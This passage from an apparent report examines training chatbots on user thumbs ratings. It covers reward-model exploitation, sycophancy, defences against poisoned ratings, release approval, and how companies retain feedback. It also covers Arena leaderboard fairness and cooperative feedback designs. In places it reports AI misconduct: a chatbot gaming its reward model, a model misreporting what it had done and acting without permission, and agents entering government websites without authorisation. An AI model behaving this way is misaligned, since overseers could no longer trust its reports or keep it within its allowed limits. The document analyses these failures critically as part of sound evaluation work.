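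A developer can also limit how far training goes. The twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons judged by a reward model trained on user conversations, but in only 43.7% of those judged by one trained on internal conversations. In the A/B test, active users engaged 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the first reward model, and afterwards they aimed to keep reward-model win rates below 65%. The next three versions did better with users. One failure is weak evidence for that exact limit, but disagreement between two reward models is a sensible warning sign. The A/B tests measured engagement, though, so they couldn't show whether users were better off.

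Independent rewards address the direction of training as well as its strength, provided they don't share the ratings' faults. They work better as minimum requirements than as terms in a weighted sum. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for predicted approval, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the second answer scores higher overall, at 0.69 to 0.62. If the developer first requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.75, only the first answer qualifies. Han and colleagues propose a similar rule to stop needless goodbyes, but haven't tested it. An independent reward can also miss the problem. Anthropic's barely changed the share of disempowering answers.

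Keeping thumbs out of training altogether preserves their value as a measurement. Once a model has learned to earn thumbs-up, a higher approval rate may mean only that the training worked. Nie and colleagues found several reasons not to train directly on predicted thumbs:

- Users often skip a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over useful questions.
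- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common.
- Approval differs so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that the reward model can score well by recognising the use instead of judging the answer.
- The reward model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

Meta still used predicted thumbs to help choose among candidate answers, then trained the chatbot on the chosen ones. This is a weaker form of training on thumbs than rewarding the chatbot for them directly, but Shapira and colleagues found that choosing the highest-scoring answers can amplify sycophancy too.

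A developer that uses ratings only for measurement can still be misled if it compares many versions. Suppose it tests 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each approval rate by one percentage point. The highest-rated version will appear about 1.9 points above average. The developer should test that version again on new users before trusting the gain.

Ratings should count for more in training when users can judge what they are rating. Programmers, for example, can at least read a code suggestion and soon find out whether it works. Cursor reports that after it trained its model on whether programmers accepted suggestions, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them, so they accepted about as many as before with fewer interruptions. Giving thumbs ratings a small weight in training is reasonable for tone and layout. For legal advice,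 medical advice and personal conflicts, it is safer to use thumbs ratings to measure the model and to train it on checked answers.

### Defences against malicious ratings

Some people may give dishonest ratings. Hillel and colleagues show that such ratings can teach a model false claims or unsafe habits without noticeably lowering its scores on general tests, so developers need to check the ratings before training and the model afterwards.

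The developer can limit how many ratings from any one account enter the training data. If the invented assistant accepted at most five a week from each account, no account could supply more than 0.05% of its 10,000 thumbs. Someone with many accounts could still get around the limit, so the developer should also look for groups of accounts that behave alike and remove near-identical prompts. Nie and colleagues remove near-duplicates and let no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations. They do this mainly to keep the data varied, but it also makes it harder for a small group to dominate.

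User approval alone shouldn't be enough to put a new factual claim or code into training. A reviewer can check the claim against a reliable source, and software can scan the code for known weaknesses. Before release, the developer can compare the new model with the old one on topics where ratings changed sharply. The developer should also record which ratings went into each version, so that it can remove bad ones and retrain. It should keep the previous version ready in case it has to withdraw the new one.

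### Approving a release

The GPT-4o episode suggests that a fall in user approval can be a reason to stop a release, but a rise shouldn't excuse a failed test of honesty or safety. The developer should set the limits before it sees the A/B results, when nobody yet has a popular version to defend.

The tests also need to cover faults that users are likely to reward. For example, the developer could write 500 prompts in which a user states a false belief and count how often each version agrees. If the old version agrees 10% of the time and the new one 16%, a test of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer should run the test on the complete update, since individually harmless changes can cause sycophancy when combined.

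On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the model's behaviour. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

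This decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update to let behaviour problems block a release, though the promise may not have caused it. The company was also under pressure after its agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by entering government websites without authorisation, and it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Neither report mentions user ratings of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if users loved a model that its testers distrusted.

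Alignment tests were still the right place to look for these faults. If an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task, the user may well press thumbs-up, as the simulated customers did when the assistant claimed to have booked their tickets. A tester who can see the agent's actions as well as its report can tell that the report is false.

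## Who controls feedback data and how control could be shared

In most feedback systems, the developer decides which judgments to collect, how to count them and whether to train on them. Users decide only whether to give a rating, and that decision can also affect what happens to the rest of their conversation.

### What companies keep after a rating

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users stop the company from training on their chats, but a rating overrides that choice. After a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the same exception and let the company use feedback "however we choose", without payment. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), turning off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting stops Google from using future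 chats to improve its models, unless the user sends feedback.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may use after a rating | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, including style settings | The feedback and, with Keep activity off, the last 24 hours of chats |
| How long it keeps the feedback | No fixed period | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years once staff have reviewed it |
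| Whether a rating overrides an opt-out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of deleting the chat | Deletion within 30 days, with exceptions | The chat goes within 30 days, but feedback has its own 5-year period | Reviewed feedback stays |

When a user rates a Gemini answer, Google collects more than the rated conversation. Suppose the tenant has turned off Keep activity, asks about a medical test in the morning and her rent in the afternoon, and then rates the answer about rent. Google would keep both chats for 72 hours even if she rated nothing, but when she submits the rating, it also collects the last 24 hours of her chats and any files in them, so the medical question may be included. If staff review the feedback, Google can keep all of this for three years, disconnected from her account.

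Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period in autumn 2025, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. In the same update, it began training on consumer chats unless users objected; it had previously needed their permission (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. It also leaves out raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user pasted their contents into the chat. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) sets no fixed period for keeping feedback; the length depends on the type of data and how the company uses it.

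A user who regrets a rating has few options. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company removes a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also gives 30 days for deleted chats but lists feedback separately, so the copy attached to a rating appears to remain after the original is deleted. Both pages explain how to delete a chat but not how to withdraw a rating. Deletion also can't undo earlier training, and Anthropic says that data stays in models it has already trained.

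Ratings can also expose an employer's data. By default, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on chats from its business products. But if an employee clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in one of Anthropic's commercial products, Anthropic may use the chat for training, so one person can release text that the employer meant to keep private. OpenAI's Playground is safer for the employer. A thumbs-down there sends OpenAI the conversation and its files, but the button works only if the organisation has enabled it.

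Companies have a good reason to store the conversation a user rates, since a thumbs-down without the text is nearly useless for finding what went wrong. Training on the conversation is a separate use, and the feedback form could ask about it separately, much as Claude Code's session survey asks before sharing the transcript.

### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a rated conversation if somebody could reasonably identify a person from it. Removing a tenant's email address is not enough if the chat includes her name or her landlord's address. A company must have a legal basis for each use of the data, tell users its purposes, and keep the data no longer than those purposes require. Users can ask for a copy of their data, a correction or, in many circumstances, erasure. The rules are stricter for information about health, religion,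 politics or sex life, all of which people discuss with chatbots.

A user's rights over a rating depend on the company's legal basis for using it. If the company relies on consent, it must make consent as easy to withdraw as it was to give, so a one-click rating would need something close to a one-click withdrawal. Google relies mainly on "legitimate interests" when it uses Gemini data, including feedback, to improve its products and models in the EU and UK. A user there would have to object instead of withdrawing consent, and Google would have to stop unless it could show compelling reasons that outweighed the user's interests. Objecting takes more effort than withdrawing consent and is easier for the company to dispute.

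In the US, rights over personal data vary by state. California, for example, lets residents see, correct and delete theirs, with exceptions. OpenAI lists similar rights in its US policy, but they depend on where the user lives.

Separating feedback from accounts protects the tenant if the data leaks, but it makes these rights harder to use because the company may be unable to find her conversation when she asks for its removal. Under the GDPR, a company doesn't have to keep extra identifying data just to answer such requests, although she can supply details that help it find the record. In a related case, Anthropic says it has limited ability to find one person's information in the personal data it has collected incidentally for training, because it doesn't link that data to individuals. A feedback system could avoid the problem by giving each user a random receipt code that identifies the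 record but not the person.

### How the interface shapes participation

Even a user with full control over her own rating would have little influence over what the company does with everyone's ratings. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's interface encourages quick individual judgments and discourages collective ones. Of the 526 users they surveyed in May 2023, 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, but only 29% had written a comment. Almost everyone who had used these features found them easy to use.

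People who wrote comments did so mainly to contribute to AI development, comment on a particular use or report bugs. Social or ethical concerns were the least common motive listed, although OpenAI had asked for reports of risks and harms when it launched ChatGPT. Only 11% of the 152 commenters had heard back from the company, though most of those who had were satisfied with the response.

Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design narrowed what people thought feedback was for. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it because everyone used the same interface. People may have written about bugs simply because bugs bothered them. A better test would randomly assign some users to a discussion forum or a different form and compare their feedback with that of users who kept the existing interface. The researchers also recruited some people through a paid survey site, where they screened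 for people who had given feedback, which probably raised the percentages.

Suppose a tenants' association finds that an AI assistant gives everyone in their city the wrong notice period. Its 30 members can each press thumbs-down, adding 30 anonymous complaints to the usual 2,000 a week, but they can't submit one documented report as a group, see whether tenants elsewhere have the same problem, or revise a rating when they learn more. About a fifth of the survey's respondents had discussed ChatGPT on other platforms, most often on X, but Cooper and Zafiroglu found no clear way for those discussions to inform development.

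### Why developers keep feedback closed

Developers have serious reasons not to publish what users send them. Rated conversations contain medical questions, company documents and stories about people who never agreed to be included. *Flywheel design space*, a chapter from a book that argues for public feedback data, accepts that developers probably can't let the public read an AI product's live database.

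Open data would also help people who want to abuse the system. Others can copy published jailbreaks, and anyone who can see exactly how ratings affect training can work out how to manipulate it. Competitors could learn from a developer's failures or train on its model's answers. A complete record might also reveal unreleased versions the developer is testing.

Checking rated conversations for private details would also take staff time. At two minutes each, the invented assistant's 10,000 rated conversations a week would take 333 hours to check, or about nine full-time jobs. A random sample of 500 would take 17 hours.

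These are good arguments for keeping raw conversations private, but they don't apply to aggregate figures. A developer could publish its response rate, approval by topic, the number of safety reports and the share of reports that led to a fix without exposing anyone's conversations. Outsiders could see, for example, whether complaints about legal advice were rising, although they couldn't verify the numbers.

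### Unequal access to Arena's votes

Arena, the public site that ranks models by visitors' votes, is more open than a company's private log. But *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, argued that a few large developers benefited far more from those votes than other developers did. Cohere had an interest in the result because its models compete on Arena, though several of the researchers came from universities.

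One complaint concerned private testing, in which developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see how they scored and choose which to release. The study identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. As with approval rates, testing many versions can raise the best score by luck alone. If chance typically moves each score by five points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about ten points above the average. A ten-point lead means a win rate of only about 51.4%, but just 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena's text ranking in November 2026.

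Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as it liked, and that the ranking showed scores only for released models. It also called the study's simulation of private testing flawed. The reply partly answers the complaint about luck, because votes cast after release would correct a score that was too high by chance. But a developer with 27 private attempts can still find the style that Arena's visitors like best. Llama 4 first scored near the top with a version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which differed from the model the public could download. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it tightened its own rules before the study appeared.

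The other main complaint was about unequal access to data. The study estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. The researchers also trained a small model with and without such data. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test built from Arena-style prompts, was 23.5% without the data and 49.9% with it. Arena fairly objected that this test used an LLM judge instead of visitors' votes, so the result doesn't show how much the data would improve a model's place in the real ranking. It is still good evidence that the data helps a developer train for the kind of prompts that Arena's visitors write.

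In July 2025 Arena published about 140,000 votes with their conversations, which gave smaller developers and outside researchers more data. But it still shows new and leading models more often, so their developers get more data than others. The study recommended a public limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. Publishing the number of versions each developer tested would be an easier first step, since readers could then judge how much selection contributed to a rank.

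### Ways to share control

Several designs would give people outside the developer some control over feedback. They differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

| Design | Who decides | What becomes public | Main cost | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated conversations | Each donor | Chats and ratings | Removing personal data | Yes, with the ShareLM plugin |
| Opt-in public data system | Each donor, within the operator's rules | Chosen good and bad chats | Building the site and checking submissions | Vincent described a first version in 2025 |
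| Trust or cooperative | Trustees, or members and their board | Whatever its rules allow | Legal work, elections and staff | Yes for health data, but only plans for chatbot feedback |
| Group deliberation | Participants advise, and the developer usually decides | Principles, votes and reasons | Recruiting people and running discussions | Yes, in company experiments |
| Scoring by agreement across groups | Whoever sets the rule and defines the groups | Scores and, ideally, the code | Finding enough raters in each group | Yes for social media notes and chatbot principles |

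### Donated conversations and public data

ShareLM, a browser plugin that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend released in 2024, lets people donate their chats with AI models to a public collection. Users can rate a response or a whole conversation. The plugin first stores chats on the user's device, so users can delete anything private before it is sent. The wider collection has more than two million conversations, but most come from earlier research datasets, so its size doesn't show how many people are willing to install a plugin.

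Donated data doesn't represent all users, because donors choose whether to join and which chats to withhold. A researcher could use it to find faults or build test questions, but not to estimate how often an assistant makes mistakes. Donating a chat may also conflict with the provider's terms. Anthropic gives users whatever rights it has in Claude's answers, but it forbids them to use the service to train competing models. It isn't clear whether someone who chats for her own purposes and later donates the chat would break that rule, so a donation site should ask for permission to use chats for evaluating models separately from permission to use them for training.

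Vincent (2025), in *Data Flywheels and Public AI*, proposes building chat donation into a public chatbot. In a data flywheel, people's use of a product generates data that improves it, which attracts more use. Vincent's first version collects "good chats" and "fail chats" that users choose to share. These chats can serve as test questions immediately and as training data once there are enough of them.

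*Flywheel design space* classifies such systems by five choices:

- where the data is stored
- when the system asks for it
- when software or people process it
- how others get access to it
- how much effort it takes to contribute

The choices constrain each other. If contributors edit a public repository directly, everyone can see each change, but few people without technical skills will take part. Vincent's preferred design keeps the public repository and adds a simple button. When a user presses it, software processes the chat and writes it to the repository for her. Another option is a website where people upload chats they have exported from other products. OpenAI lets most personal users export their ChatGPT data, but members of business workspaces generally can't do so themselves.

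Sharing is off by default in this design, which makes consent clearer but brings in fewer contributors. The chapter suggests that a one-click setting to share everything would attract a smaller group who each contributed a lot. A few enthusiastic users could then supply most of the data, worsening a problem that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings already have.

### Trusts and cooperatives

Few people want to study the terms of every request for their data, but a trust or cooperative can do this and decide for them. In a trust, trustees hold rights over the data and have a legal duty to act for the people it came from. In a cooperative, the members own the organisation and elect its board. Either would have bargaining power that a single user lacks. It could, for instance, offer developers 5,000 checked conversations in return for a public response to every serious fault.

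MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, already stores its members' health records and lets them decide whether to share those records with particular research projects. For chatbot feedback, *Flywheel design space* describes a system in which people spend some time once a year choosing which organisations to join, then delegate most decisions to them. The chapter suggests starting with one or two pilot cooperatives, each with its own bylaws and release schedule. The feedback cooperatives are still only plans, and nobody yet knows whether enough members would turn out to vote to keep the boards accountable.

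A cooperative could eventually avoid collecting the conversations. In federated learning, each person's device trains a copy of the model on local data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them with changes from other devices. This keeps the tenant's chat on her computer, but it makes errors harder to trace because nobody can read the conversation behind a bad update. Updates can also leak information about the data, so the system needs further protection. A small set of readable conversations would be more useful for finding out why an assistant gets rent law wrong.

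### Deliberation about model behaviour

Ratings record what people already want, whereas a discussion lets them hear other views and change their minds. Discussion suits questions such as whether an assistant should advise a user to confront a relative, but not questions somebody can look up, such as whether the law requires thirty or sixty days' notice.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles and compared it with one trained on principles its own staff had written. The two were about equally helpful, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in a standard test. Participants didn't discuss the proposals face to face, so the process was closer to a structured poll than to a citizens'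 assembly.

Cooper and Zafiroglu describe other experiments. OpenAI funded research into democratic input, and Meta held community forums on rules for generative AI. Google's STELA project held discussions with historically underrepresented groups in the US about what they wanted from models. Most of these projects, though not STELA, assumed that participants should reach a consensus. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that a company with a commercial interest in agreement may play down real conflicts. They also point out that participants comment on a model's outputs but have no say in what the company builds or where it sells it.

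They would prefer lasting arrangements with groups that AI affects, such as workshops in education, healthcare and journalism, so that participants have time to learn how a system works and can return when it changes. Workshops would cost far more than collecting thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If 60 people met for two days and received $150 a day each, their pay alone would come to $18,000, before travel, staff and translation. A developer couldn't hold workshops for every release, but it could hold them for the rules that many releases share. To give the group real influence, the developer should promise in advance to answer each recommendation in public and explain any it rejects.

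### Rewarding agreement across groups

Averages let a large group outvote a small one, as the earlier example of fluent readers and language learners showed. Some systems instead look for answers that people with opposing views both approve of. X, the social media company, does this in Community Notes, where users write notes that add context to posts. The system predicts each rating with the formula

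rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous rater u tends to be, and f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software learns that scale from past ratings, without asking people for their politics. What remains, i_n, is how helpful people find the note once the formula has accounted for their viewpoints. X shows the note only if this number is high enough.

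Suppose μ is 0.5, raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are +1 and −1. If one side rates a note 0.9 and the other 0.1, the best fit is f_n = 0.4 and i_n = 0, so the note gets no credit for its popularity with one side. If both sides rate it 0.8, f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.3.

The approach has drawbacks for rating chatbot answers. Most proposed notes never win enough agreement to appear, but an assistant has to respond even when people disagree. Groups can also agree on a mistake or disagree about a fact. If tenants like the correct sixty-day answer and landlords dislike it, the rule may favour a vague reply that offends neither. Agreement across groups is therefore a reasonable guide to tone, fairness and the choice of principles, but a checker should settle facts before anyone votes.

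### A specification for a community-run system

These parts can fit together in one small system. Suppose tenants' and landlords' associations form a cooperative to improve AI advice about renting. Each side elects half the board, and the cooperative employs a housing lawyer to check facts. It accepts conversations with any assistant, and all its figures here are illustrative. Each record has the following fields:

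| Field | Example | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | A random number | Yes |
| Product and model version | As the product displays them | Yes |
| Month and legal area | October 2026, the state or country | Yes |
| Question and answer | The edited conversation | Only with permission |
| User's judgments | Correct: cannot tell. Useful: yes | Yes |
| Marked passage and comment | "thirty days" | Only with permission |
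| Contributor's role | Tenant, landlord or other | Only in totals |
| Lawyer's verdict and source | Wrong, with the relevant law | Yes |
| Permissions | Evaluation yes, publication yes, training no | Yes |
| Scrambled receipt code | Lets the contributor find the record | No |

The record must include the jurisdiction because the same answer can be right in one place and wrong in another. It contains no name, email address or account number. The public record also omits the contributor's role, which could help a landlord recognise his tenant.

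Sharing is off until the contributor presses a button, which opens a preview of the exact text the cooperative will receive. She then chooses whether researchers may use it to evaluate models, whether the cooperative may publish it, and whether developers may train on it. Refusing one use doesn't affect the others. The cooperative keeps a copy of the consent wording she saw and asks her again before using the record for anything new.

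Software on the tenant's device first replaces names, addresses and contact details with labels such as "[landlord]". She checks the result, and then a trained reviewer checks it again. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain 1,000 identifying details. If the software removes 95% of them, contributors catch half of the remaining 50, and reviewers catch 80% of the last 25, five details get through. A rare combination of facts, such as a flat above a village's only bakery, can identify someone without a name, so reviewers should be able to generalise or reject such records. The tenant can't consent on her landlord's behalf, which is another reason to remove his details.

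Reviewing 1,000 records a month at five minutes each would take 83 hours. If the lawyer also spent 20 minutes on each of 100 disputed answers, the total would be about 117 hours, or roughly three-quarters of a full-time job. The associations could pay for this through membership fees or by charging developers for early access to the checked records. They should cap the share of income from any one developer, since a cooperative that depended on one company might hesitate to criticise it.

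The original conversation never leaves the contributor's device, and the edited version stays there for seven days in case she changes her mind. The cooperative deletes unpublished records after two years. It reviews published ones every year and removes those that are no longer useful, for example because the law has changed. It can keep totals longer if they are too large to identify anyone.

The lawyer settles questions of fact. For matters of judgment, such as which draft of a letter about repairs is fairest, tenants and landlords both vote on the drafts that have passed the check. The cooperative then scores each draft with a rule that Polis, an online tool for collecting opinions, also uses:

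score = Π_g (a_g + 1) / (n_g + 2)

Here n_g is the number of people in group g who voted, a_g is the number who approved, and Π multiplies the groups' results together. Adding 1 to a_g and 2 to n_g pulls the result for a very small group towards one half, so two or three votes can't produce an extreme score.

| | Tenants who approve | Landlords who approve | Overall approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
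| Draft A | 144 of 160 | 8 of 40 | 76% | 0.19 |
| Draft B | 112 of 160 | 26 of 40 | 69% | 0.45 |

Draft A has the higher average, but Draft B wins because both groups mostly accept it. The cooperative publishes each group's votes with the score, so readers can see who disagreed. It also requires at least 20 votes from each group and allows one vote per member. A weakness of the rule is that landlords could block any draft by voting against it together. If no draft wins a majority in both groups, the cooperative should publish the disagreement and let the board discuss it instead of declaring a winner.

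When the tenant submits her record, she gets a random receipt code, and the cooperative stores only a scrambled version of the code. She can withdraw the record at any time by entering the code, without giving a reason or creating an account. The cooperative deletes the record within seven days, leaves it out of the next public release and recalculates the affected totals. It also sends a removal notice to everyone who has downloaded the data, and the data licence requires them to delete their copies.

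She can't use the code to recall a copy from someone who ignores the licence, or to remove the conversation's influence from a model that has already been trained on it. The preview has to show these limits before she agrees to publication or training. If those risks worry her, she can allow only evaluation. The record then stays on the cooperative's servers, where approved researchers can run tests but can't download the text.
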